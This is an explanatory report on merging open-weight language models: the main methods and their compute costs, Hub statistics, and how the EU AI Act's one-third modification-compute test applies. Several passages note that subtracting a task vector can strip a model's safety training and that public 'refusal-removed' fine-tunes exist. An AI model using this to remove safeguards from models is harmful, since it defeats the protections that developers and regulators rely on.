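# Merged AI models and safety rules triggered by modification compute

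## Fine-tuned models and rules that count compute

Model merging combines two or more existing AI models, called parent models, into one by doing arithmetic on the numbers inside them. It needs very little computation. Under several AI safety rules, chiefly the European Union's AI Act, the amount of computation helps determine which models need close attention and whether someone has altered another party's model enough to take on duties for the result. Since a merge can change a model considerably with so little computation, whether it falls outside these rules depends on whether they count only the merging party's computation or also the computation used to make the parent models.

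### Weights, base models and adapters

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe a model as numeric values, called parameters, in a certain arrangement, called the architecture. Training adjusts the values as data passes through the model. The parameters, also called weights, determine the model's output for a given input. A user can steer a model with instructions for one conversation, but a lasting change in the model itself is a change in its weights.

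Training usually comes in stages. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. This produces a base model. Fine-tuning trains that model further, on far less data, to give it a skill, a style or a way of behaving. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), an interpretability paper, gives a typical pair. Meta pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B on more than 15 trillion tokens, then trained it further to hold a conversation, which produced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two models have the same architecture and the same number of weights, and differ only in the values of those weights.

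Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory, so many people instead train only small add-on modules called adapters. Yu and Choi (2025) work with this kind of fine-tuning in *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging*. The best-known kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer of the model multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and learns a correction to it, the product BA of two thin matrices. A W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a size that occurs in Llama-3.1-8B, holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows (16 is the "rank", which the person doing the fine-tuning chooses), the two together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. BA has the same shape as W, so anyone can later replace W with W + BA, which produces an ordinary model with slightly different weights.

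### Model hubs and who answers for a derivative

Some developers keep their model's weights private and sell access to the model, while others publish the weights. Anyone can download published weights, modify them and publish the result, and the original developer may never find out.

Much of this traffic goes through the Hub, a website run by the company Hugging Face. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) describes it as a public platform where each model has a version-controlled repository, often with a "model card" that documents it. The 2020 revision of *HuggingFace's Transformers* (2019) reports that the Hub held 2,097 user models that year and that users could load any of them with two lines of code. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the Hub passed two million public models in 2025, with 13 million users.

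A large share of these are derivatives. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) defines a derived model as one that takes another model's weights and trains them further, merges them or quantizes them (stores the numbers at lower precision to save memory). Copying only the architecture does not count. Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, had more than 113,000 derivatives as of a March 2026 Hugging Face report. A later report from the company, which Constellation Research quotes, counted 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day through July.

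Fine-tuned models often come from individuals rather than companies. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) records that the ten most downloaded models on the Hugging Face Hub in August 2023 included a Facebook speech recogniser that a Brazilian PhD student had fine-tuned. According to Hugging Face, independent developers accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the family relations among 1.86 million models on the Hub. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations, and some lineages ran to nearly 40 generations. Merges were considerably rarer than fine-tunes, adapters or quantizations. They also don't fit a simple family tree, because a merged model has more than one parent.

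The study's findings on documentation matter more here. Where a parent model and its derivative both had model cards, the parent's was on average about twice as long, and roughly 30% of derivatives had cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. Licences also became more permissive from parent to derivative. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the agreement, but when a derivative of a Gemma model carried a different licence, it was most often Apache-2.0 or MIT, neither of which requires passing on the Gemma agreement. The study covers only relationships that uploaders declared, so documentation across all derivatives is probably even sparser.

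Suppose one company trains and publishes a model, a second party fine-tunes it, and a third combines that version with another developer's model. Who must test the final model, document it and answer for any harm it does? The original developer tested different weights and had no say in the later changes. The last person in the chain chose what to change, but may be a student with one graphics card, no knowledge of the original training data and no means of running a serious safety evaluation. Applying the rules to everyone who modifies a model would give hobbyists duties meant for large companies, while applying them only to the first developer would leave later changes unexamined.

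The AI Act places its duties on the "provider", roughly whoever develops a model and puts it on the market under their own name. According to published answers on the Act from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, a provider of a general-purpose model must produce technical documentation for the authorities, information for the firms that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Open-source releases are exempt from some of this paperwork. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the most regulated class, must also run adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not they release it openly. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover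 or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company's duties therefore depend on whether it counts as a provider and of which class of model, and the Commission relies on computing power to decide both.

### Measuring training compute

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. In Heim and Koessler's example, an NVIDIA A100 processor can do 312 trillion operations a second, so running at that speed for a week it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

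The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer two ways of estimating the total. One starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed and the share of that speed in actual use. The other needs only two facts about the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. The forward pass takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, takes about four. The formula suits large "dense" models, which use every weight for every token, and it leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens,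 it gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23 in its table of models.

A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens makes a convenient reference. These are the rounded figures for Meta's Llama 3 8B, as *Efficient allocation of image recognition and LLM tasks on multi-GPU system* (2025) gives them, and the sum is

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

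The original training run would take a single A100 at full speed about 73 years. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens, a respectable amount of text for a hobby project, takes 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP by the formula, or a little over four hours on the same chip. The original run was 150,000 times as large. An adapter reduces the fine-tuning compute by perhaps a third, because the frozen weights aren't updated, but every token still has to pass through the entire model.

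### Why regulators count it

Compute appeals to regulators partly because they and the developer can estimate it roughly before training starts, once the developer has chosen P and D. A model's capabilities can't be tested until it exists. Heim and Koessler add that compute is easy to calculate, that outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without learning trade secrets, and that it rises with the developer's spending, which keeps the burden off small firms.

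Training compute is linked to risk through scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error tends to fall as its training compute rises. Lower error tends to go with greater general ability, and greater ability tends to go with more potential for harm, both because some skills, such as hacking, serve attackers as well as defenders and because people rely more on a capable model. Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and they concede that better training methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability, so models at a fixed threshold become more capable over time. They argue that regulators should use compute as a first filter to choose which models to examine, then use tests of those models to decide what developers must do. They think direct measures of capability or risk would track the danger better but are much harder to obtain early on.

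The European Commission reasons similarly about generality. It thinks a full list of the tasks that make a model "general-purpose" would be unworkable, and prefers a single number, training compute, which combines the model's size with the amount of its training data. In one of its examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, below the Commission's threshold of 10^23. A smaller model, with 600 million parameters, exceeds the threshold at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

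### Absolute and relative thresholds

That line is an absolute threshold, meaning a fixed number of FLOP that is the same for every model. The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it generates language, or makes images or video from text. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is still not general-purpose, and a versatile model below the line may be. The AI Act itself sets a second absolute threshold, presuming systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. The 8-billion-parameter reference model's training compute is about seven times the first threshold and about one-fourteenth of the second.

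A relative threshold compares the compute used for a modification with the compute used to train the original model. The Commission uses one, set at a third of the original training compute, as its indicative test of when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. It argues from the formula that training on the same data takes ten times as much compute for a model with ten times the parameters, so a fixed number of FLOP would cover people who modify large models but not those who make the same changes to small ones. With a fraction, the parameter count cancels out. If all the weights take part in training, the share of compute equals the share of tokens, which is 100 million over 15 trillion in the example above.

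The idea applies less well to modifications than to whole models, because scaling laws describe pre-training and, as Heim and Koessler point out, do not cover compute used for fine-tuning. They put fine-tuning at usually around 1% of pre-training compute, and at about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Yet they also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training, including fine-tuning, can help a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They conclude that regulators should count pre-training alone. The AI Act instead includes fine-tuning in the cumulative total. These figures are from 2024, and the European Commission expects the compute used for modifications to grow.

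The mismatch between the two estimates is a problem for a relative threshold. The Commission justifies its threshold by the expectation that a modification of that size will change a model significantly, which is plausible. But a rule that exempts everything below the threshold also assumes that a modification using little compute changes the model little, and the evidence on fine-tuning already casts doubt on that assumption. Merging casts further doubt on it. Simple averaging of weights uses no training data, so D is zero and the formula puts the merging party's own training compute at zero.

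## How weights are merged and what it costs

A merge still takes some computation, because a program has to read every weight of every parent and combine the values. Most merges still use methods that researchers developed between 2022 and 2024. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), a survey from the Chinese company Tencent, gives the formulas. The merging party doesn't need to program them, because MergeKit, a free toolkit from 2024, can run a merge from a short configuration file that specifies the parents, the method and a few settings.

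### Averaging and task vectors

The simplest merge is a mean. For N parents with weights θ₁ to θ_N,

θ_merged = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_N) / N

The program averages the parents' weights position by position, so the first weight of the merged model is the mean of the parents' first weights, and so on through all eight billion. The merging party can also favour one parent, for example by taking 70% of its value and 30% of another's.

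Wortsman and colleagues popularized the method in 2022 as "model soups". They averaged the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one image-recognition model. Their "greedy soup" method starts with one model and adds the others one at a time, keeping each only if the new average does better on examples set aside for testing. According to Song and Zheng, greedy soups consistently beat both the individual models and the average of all of them.

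In 2023 Ilharco and colleagues proposed working with the changes that fine-tuning makes. Subtracting the base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's weights gives a task vector:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

The merging party then adds scaled task vectors back to the base model, a method called task arithmetic:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Each coefficient λ sets how much one fine-tune contributes to the merge. With N parents and every λ at 1/N, the formula gives the plain average again. Larger coefficients strengthen the specialised skills but can damage the base model's general abilities. The LoRA adapters from the previous section fit the formula directly, since the product BA is already the change to the matrix W. Someone with two adapters for the same model can merge them by computing W + λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂.

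A negative coefficient pushes the model away from whatever the fine-tune taught it. Researchers have used this to make models less toxic, and the same subtraction can remove safety training.

*When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents the main merging methods as a single formula, θ_base + Σ λᵢ f(τᵢ), in which only the function f differs. In task arithmetic, f leaves each task vector τᵢ unchanged. Other methods edit each vector before adding it, because task vectors can interfere with each other.

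### Interference, TIES and DARE

The table uses a hypothetical model with only four weights and two fine-tunes of it, one for mathematics and one for Italian. It shows how far each fine-tune moved each weight and what two merging methods do with those changes.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics task vector | +0.6 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Italian task vector | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
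| **Plain average** | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Mathematics, trimmed | +0.6 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Italian, trimmed | −0.4 | 0 | +0.7 | 0 |
| Sign of the trimmed sum | + | + | + | none |
| **TIES** | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.7 | 0 |

The plain average works badly for the first weight. The mathematics fine-tune raised it and the Italian fine-tune lowered it, so the average leaves it almost where it was in the base model, which had learned neither skill. On the second and third weights, only one fine-tune made a large change. The other's small change, which may be little more than training noise, partly cancels it, and dividing by two shrinks what is left. Setting both coefficients to 1 instead gives changes of +0.2, +0.4, +0.6 and 0, which reverses most of the shrinkage but does not resolve the conflict on the first weight.

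TIES, which Yadav and colleagues published in 2023, deals with this in three steps. It first trims each task vector, keeping the largest changes (here the top half) and setting the rest to zero. It then adds up the remaining changes to each weight and takes the sign of the total. One large change can outweigh two small ones in this step, although descriptions of TIES often call it a majority vote. Finally, it averages only the changes that have the same sign as the total, multiplies the result by a coefficient λ (1 in the table) and adds it to the base model.

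In the example, the merged model keeps both fine-tunes' large changes to the second and third weights in full. On the first weight, it keeps the mathematics change and discards the Italian change of −0.4. TIES therefore resolves a conflict by keeping one change and discarding the other, and if Italian depended heavily on that weight, the merged model will be worse at Italian.

DARE (Yu et al., 2024) randomly sets each change in a task vector to zero with probability p and divides the remaining changes by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, a change of 0.02 becomes 0.2 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so its average value is still 0.02. This can work because most changes from fine-tuning are small and largely redundant, and because each output of a layer sums thousands of weighted inputs, so many of the random errors cancel. DARE also reduces conflicts between task vectors. If it keeps a tenth of the changes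 in each of two vectors, both have a nonzero change at only about 1% of positions. Merging parties can use DARE first and then use TIES to resolve the remaining conflicts.

It isn't clear how much these refinements help with large language models. Song and Zheng cite a 2025 comparison by Hitit and colleagues, who tried six methods on four open-weight language models. Only task arithmetic reliably improved on the starting models, and the newer methods often made performance markedly worse. Timilsina and colleagues compared six methods on medical versions of the language model Mistral-7B and found that plain averaging was a robust baseline.

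The sign conflict in the toy example is a real problem, but fixing it doesn't guarantee a good merge, and it may not be the main reason merges fail. Cao and colleagues (2026), whose work Song and Zheng also describe, studied combinations of specialised models that collapsed after merging whatever method they used. The collapses had almost no relation to how often the task vectors disagreed in sign. A much better predictor was how differently the parents represented the same material in the values that pass between their layers. Tests on Llama and Qwen models in *Will it Merge?* (2026) also suggest that a fact survives merging better when the base model had already learned it fairly well.

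### Spherical interpolation and layer stacking

Averaging can also shrink the weights as a whole. If two lists of weights both have length 1 (length in the geometric sense, the square root of the sum of squares) and point at right angles to each other, their average has a length of only 0.71. Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, moves along an arc from one parent to the other instead of cutting straight across:

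θ_merged = [sin((1 − α)Ω) / sin Ω] θ_A + [sin(αΩ) / sin Ω] θ_B

Here Ω is the angle between the two parents, and α is the fraction of the distance along the arc, from 0 to 1. Halfway between the perpendicular parents, both coefficients are 0.71 and the result has length 1. The formula takes two parents at a time, and people merging models usually apply it to each layer separately. When Ω is very small, the coefficients are almost exactly 1 − α and α, as in an ordinary weighted average, so SLERP makes little difference. Song and Zheng report that its advantage fades for closely related models.

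A language model passes text through a series of layers. Layer stacking builds a model by taking some layers from one parent and some from another, with no arithmetic on the weights. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) joined layers from a base model to layers from its chat version, once with Llama 2 and once with Qwen 2.5, using MergeKit's "passthrough" method, which copies layers without averaging, rescaling or training. The parent that supplied the first layers also supplied the table that turns tokens into numbers, and the other parent supplied the final part that turns the result into a prediction.

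People also interleave or repeat layers, and some call the results "Frankenmerges". Such a model can have more layers, and so more weights, than either parent, although nobody has trained it at the larger size.

### Why the parents need a shared base

Methods that combine values position by position need parents with the same architecture. If a matrix has 4,096 columns in one model and 5,120 in the other, the extra columns have nothing to combine with. Even models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model can be incompatible. *MergeBench* (2025), a benchmark for merging specialised models, reports such cases, caused by differences in tokenizers (which split text into tokens) or architecture. For example, adding tokens during fine-tuning can make one parent's token table larger than the other's.

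Matching shapes aren't enough, because two models can do the same job with their parts in a different order. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x and y, and two internal units. Unit 1 picks up x, unit 2 picks up y, and the output is unit 1 minus unit 2. In a second network, unit 1 picks up y, unit 2 picks up x, and the output is unit 2 minus unit 1. Both networks compute x − y. If their weights are averaged, each unit picks up half of x and half of y. The output weights, +1 and −1 in one network and −1 and +1 in the other, average to zero, so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

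A layer with n units has n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so two networks trained from separate random starting points will almost never have their units in matching positions. Fine-tunes of the same base model avoid this problem because they start with the same units in the same places, and fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little. Unit 500, for example, generally has a similar function in all of them.

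Researchers often describe the same condition in terms of loss, the measure of a model's prediction error. Imagine moving in a straight line from one parent's weights to the other's and measuring the loss along the way. If it rises well above that of the worse parent, there is a barrier between the two, and an average from the middle of the line will probably perform badly. Fine-tunes of one base usually lie in the same "basin", with no high barrier between them. Song and Zheng give a formula for how bad the halfway point can be, under simplifying assumptions:

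loss of the average − average loss of the parents ≤ (S / 8) × d²

Here d is the distance between the two sets of weights and S measures how sharply the loss can curve. Doubling the distance between the parents could quadruple the damage from merging, which is one reason long or very different fine-tuning runs make merging riskier.

In practice, researchers treat a common base as a requirement. *MERGE³* (2025) calls merging arbitrary models infeasible, and all 27 models in its experiments started from Mistral-7B. *Model Merging* (2026) sets the same condition. Some programs can merge models without a common base by finding matching units and reordering one model to fit the other, and a 2026 method by Cui and colleagues matches parts across different architectures. These methods need more computation, and Song and Zheng consider merging across architectures to be at an early stage.

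An ordinary merge can combine two Llama fine-tunes but can't average a Llama model with a Qwen model. Its parent models also share a single pre-training run, which matters for any rule that adds up the compute used to train them.

Suitable parent models are plentiful. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) draws on 12 public fine-tunes of each base model. Those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct include versions for Italian, Japanese and finance, and one whose maker had removed its tendency to refuse requests.

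### Counting the operations

Suppose someone merges three fine-tunes of the 8-billion-parameter reference model by task arithmetic. For each weight, the program subtracts the base value from each parent's value (three operations), multiplies each difference by its coefficient (three more) and adds the results to the base value (another three). That makes nine operations per weight:

9 × (8 × 10⁹) = 7.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

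Pre-training took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the merge uses one ten-trillionth as much. A plain average needs only two additions and a division per weight, or 2.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP in total. TIES also has to find the largest changes and compare signs, but even if it used a hundred times as much compute as task arithmetic, it would use only about one hundred-billionth as much as pre-training.

Running the merged model takes about two operations per weight for each token, or 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. The merge therefore takes about as much compute as processing four or five tokens. An A100 at full speed would finish the merge's arithmetic in about a quarter of a millisecond. Most of the time goes to reading and writing files on disk. At two bytes per weight, the three parents and the base model take up 64 gigabytes, and the merged model takes up another 16. The merge doesn't require a graphics card. Ma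 and colleagues call the standard methods "nearly free".

Fine-tuning the parent models took far more compute than merging them. If each parent's maker trained it on 100 million tokens, the three runs together took 1.44 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 200 million times as much as the merge. But other people did that training, perhaps months earlier, and the merging party only downloaded the results.

### Searching for a good recipe

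Whoever merges models has to choose the parent models, the method and the coefficients, and there is no dependable way to predict which choice will work best. With three parents and a 32-layer model, there are 3³², or about 1.9 × 10¹⁵, ways to choose just which parent supplies each layer.

Evolutionary search automates the trial and error. The program generates random recipes, builds a merged model from each and scores the models on test questions. It then generates new recipes that resemble the successful ones and repeats the process. Akiba and colleagues, whose method Song and Zheng treat as the landmark, searched over the mixing coefficients and the order of the layers. They combined a Japanese language model with one specialised in mathematics. The merged model was among the best at solving mathematical problems in Japanese, which neither parent could do well.

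The scoring makes this expensive. Song and Zheng put a typical search at hundreds of candidates. Assume 300 candidates, each tested on 1,000 questions of 500 tokens, counting both question and answer. At two operations per weight per token, one test takes

2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 500,000 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

and all 300 take 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Building the 300 merged models adds about 2 × 10¹³, which is negligible. An A100 at full speed would need a little over two hours for the whole search, though real hardware runs well below full speed when generating text. The total is 33 million times the cost of a single merge, but still only half the cost of fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens.

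This computation is inference, which means running a finished model to produce output. There is no backward pass, so the program never calculates how any individual weight affects the error. Each candidate's weights stay fixed while it answers the questions, and the scores influence only the next set of recipes.

The search could fairly be described as having the same effect as training, since test results determine the final model's weights, but the same is true when a person tries ten recipes by hand and keeps the best. The search is much more limited than ordinary training. It adjusts perhaps a few dozen or a few hundred numbers in a recipe, and if it uses plain weighted averages, every model it can produce is a mixture of the parents.

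Some merging methods come closer to training. For each weight, Fisher-weighted averaging counts a parent's value more heavily if the weight matters more in that parent. To measure this, the program runs examples through each parent and does a backward pass, but it doesn't update the parent. With 500,000 tokens for each of three parents, the six-operation formula gives 7.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Other methods use backward passes to learn the mixing coefficients, which seems right to call training.

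| Step, for the 8-billion-parameter reference model | FLOP | Fraction of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1 in 150,000 |
| Evolutionary search, 300 candidates | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1 in 300,000 |
| Fisher weights for three parents | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10 million |
| Task arithmetic with three parents | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1 in 10 trillion |

People who merge models can considerably reduce the compute a search needs. They can score candidates on a small sample of questions and run the full test only on the best few, or use Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the score depends on the coefficients and needs fewer trials. *MERGE³* makes evolutionary merging feasible on a consumer graphics card.

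### How common merges are

Ma and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that public hubs hold "tens of thousands of merges", which is the most recent figure but a rough one. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on the Hugging Face Hub on 28 February 2026, so merges probably make up a few per cent of the total at most.

The true number of merges is probably higher than any count of labelled ones. Hugging Face (2026) lets users filter the Hub for merges, but the filter depends on the information the Hub has about a model's origins, and a merge uploaded without naming its parents looks like an unrelated model. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that fewer than 30% of models on the Hub specify a parent.

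A count of repositories is also a poor measure of use, since most models on the Hub attract almost no attention. Wu and colleagues started with 967,002 repositories that were at least six months old and reasonably large, and only 66,909, about 7%, had two or more likes. Merged language models seem to do better than most. In the *Atlas* study, they were often more popular than their parents. They also had on average 30% more influence, measured by downloads of a model's descendants, than unmerged models from the same parents. Merging may not be the cause, because people tend to choose parents that already perform well. Merges have also reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of open models, which brought them publicity.

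There is almost no technical barrier left to making a merged model. Members of the public can use a graphical version of MergeKit on a web page, and the mergekit community account on the Hub collects models they have made this way. One of them is a 14-billion-parameter TIES merge of Qwen2.5 models, nearly twice the size of the reference model.

If merging becomes more common, it will also make models harder to trace, because a merge can join separate family trees. Laufer and colleagues suggest that nearly all the models on the Hub could eventually belong to one network.

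### Merging inside laboratories

AI companies merge models too, usually their own. Song and Zheng's main industrial example is Kimi k1.5, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A model that reasons at great length is accurate but expensive to run. Moonshot merged such a model with one that gives short answers, to keep some of the reasoning ability without the long output. Many later projects have used the same idea, adjusting the mixing coefficient to control how much the merged model reasons before it answers.

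Merging also lets developers reuse checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different moments or from different training runs. A large project produces many of them, and one may be better at code while another follows instructions more reliably. Khalifa and colleagues (2024) worked with models of around 100 billion parameters and searched for the best coefficients for merging a pool of checkpoints, including ones that developers would normally discard. The merged models came close to the best available trade-offs between skills. Task arithmetic with three models of that size would take about 9 × 10¹¹ FLOP, which is still trivial. Merging can also combine models for different languages. Dmonte and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each language and merged them, which cost less to train and maintain than a single multilingual run.

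Averaging may even be part of the training run itself. Some developers keep a running average of the weights and update it after every step:

average after step t = α × (average after step t − 1) + (1 − α) × (weights at step t)

With α = 0.999, the average mostly reflects the last few thousand steps, which smooths out random fluctuations near the end of training. Averaging the last few checkpoints was already standard practice in machine translation in 2017. The arithmetic is much the same as in a merge of other developers' models from the Hub, but nobody would call an average of checkpoints a new model by a new developer. A company that merges its own checkpoints can work out the total compute from its training logs, while someone who merges three downloaded fine-tunes has to rely on what their developers published.

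## How the EU's one-third test counts a merge

The AI Act recognises that modifying a general-purpose model can produce a new one, but it doesn't specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission set the one-third criterion for this in guidelines published on 18 July 2025 as C(2025) 5045. The official text, adopted on 19 November 2025, is C(2025) 7719. Paragraph numbers differ between the two versions, so a citation of "paragraph 63" should include the version's date. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so for now a merging party has to follow them.

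### The test for a significant change

Under the guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (July paragraph 62). The one-third criterion, in the next paragraph, is the Commission's indicator of such a change:

modification compute > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

The threshold for the 8-billion-parameter reference model is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. By the 6PD formula, a modifier would have to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens to reach it.

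If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, perhaps because the developer never published the number of training tokens, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it isn't. For the reference model, the substitute would be 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about one-seventh of the true threshold and therefore stricter. The guidelines provide no substitute figure when the modifier doesn't know how much compute went into the modification. That can easily happen in a merge if the parents' fine-tuning counts, because other people did the fine-tuning.

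It is less clear how much depends on the number. The guidelines call the one-third criterion "indicative" and require a case-by-case assessment. The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes the number sound like the whole test, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. Lawyers and compliance specialists read the guidelines more broadly. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that compute isn't the only possible evidence of a significant change. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) treats significant change as the overarching rule and warns that the one-third criterion may miss modifications that alter a model's risks with little compute.

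A merge could make someone a provider even if it uses far less compute than the threshold. The guidelines take their idea of a new product from the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, which refers to important changes to a product "aiming to modify its original performance, purpose or type". Many merges are made for that reason, including Akiba and colleagues' merge for solving mathematical problems in Japanese.

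Endal and colleagues also cite Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, who count as substantial modifications both changes to a model's core architecture and jailbreaking by manipulating its parameters. Their types of modification don't include merging. But stacking layers to make a model with more layers than its parents arguably changes the architecture, and subtracting a task vector to remove safety training certainly manipulates parameters.

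The guidelines don't specify how large a change in capabilities must be or how to measure it. Researchers have prepared behavioural tests for the Commission, but for now the compute ratio is the only part of the test that a merging party can calculate.

### The reasons for the threshold

The Commission justifies the threshold partly by its expectation that anyone who exceeds it will have used a significant amount of new data, which the provider's copyright policy and data summary should then cover. A plain merge uses no new data. The parent models were fine-tuned on data, but the merging party didn't choose it and may not know what it was.

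This affects both whether the duties apply and what they would contain. A modifier who becomes a provider only has to document the modification, and the copyright policy and data summary only cover the data used in it. For a merge, that means either no data or data from somebody else's project. A summary that lists no data would be accurate but useless, and a full one would require information that many model cards don't provide.

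Another reason applies only to systemic-risk models. The Commission thinks the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the model's systemic risk, so the modifier should assess it. This argument fits merging well because the original developer can't test every possible merge. Twelve compatible fine-tunes give 4,083 combinations of two or more, even before considering different merging methods and coefficients, and most of the fine-tunes won't exist when the developer does its first risk assessment.

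A developer that publishes its weights knows that people will merge them, and it could test some representative merges, just as it can test representative fine-tunes. So it can foresee the general kind of change, if not the particular result. But how hard a result is to foresee has little to do with how much compute the modifier uses. If that difficulty justifies putting duties on people who merge models, it does so even when the merge uses little compute.

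The Commission also argues that authorities, and companies that build on a model, may need to know about changes in its properties. This argument applies to any merge that changes the model noticeably. A company that builds a medical product on a merged model needs to know what that model can do, and may not be able to learn this from the parent models' test results.

The Commission's argument for using a fraction instead of a fixed number of FLOP, that it treats large and small models equally, also holds for merge arithmetic. Task arithmetic with N parents takes about 3N operations per weight, and pre-training takes about 6D, so for a model with P parameters the ratio is

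3NP / 6PD = N / 2D

The number of parameters cancels out of the ratio of merging compute to original training compute, as the Commission intended. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the ratio exceeds one third only if the merging party combines more than ten trillion models.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion. It calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" and expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more compute. That may happen with fine-tuning, but merging has moved toward using less compute, since people adopted it largely because it avoids training.

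### Two definitions of training compute

The ratio above includes only the arithmetic that the merging party performs. The annex to the guidelines determines whether anything else counts. It defines training compute in two ways (paragraph 118 of the July text, although that text's cross-references point to paragraph 115).

For a model without systemic risk, training compute is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model has systemic risk, the annex uses cumulative training compute, which as a general rule includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

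The cumulative figure can be much larger. If a developer uses a model to generate 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, the developer has to count the compute for all 100. It can leave out purely diagnostic tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training.

An evolutionary search for a merging recipe is hard to classify. It seems diagnostic because it consists mostly of running tests, but the test scores determine the final weights. The case of the 100 training examples suggests that a merging party should count every candidate, including the ones it rejects. Counting them all makes little practical difference, because the 300-candidate search in the previous section took 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a search would need 100,000 times as many candidates to reach the one-third threshold.

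The annex also explicitly covers merging (July paragraph 121). If someone creates a model by combining weights, for example by merging or averaging them, the compute used to train those weights counts towards the new model's cumulative training compute. The Commission treats merging more strictly than distillation (training one model on another's outputs), where the parent model's training compute doesn't count, although both methods can pass abilities from one model to another.

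There is a reasonable case that the merging paragraph also applies to modification compute. The annex is presented as guidance for all the compute thresholds, including the one for modifiers, and the one-third criterion uses the annex's definition of training compute. Also, when a modification consists of adding other models' weights, the change results from the training of those weights.

But the paragraph refers to the cumulative training compute "of the model", while the one-third criterion concerns compute "used for the modification". Someone who downloads three fine-tunes and merges them hasn't used the compute that trained them, at least in the ordinary sense of "used". The annex also applies the cumulative definition only in connection with systemic risk.

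Under the wording, the answer probably depends on whether the original model has systemic risk. If it doesn't, the narrow definition applies, and the merging paragraph has no obvious role in the one-third test. If it does, the cumulative definition applies, and the merging paragraph applies too. Neither answer is certain. Even under the narrow definition, someone could argue that the parents' fine-tuning contributed directly to the merged weights, since those are a weighted sum of the parents' fine-tuned weights.

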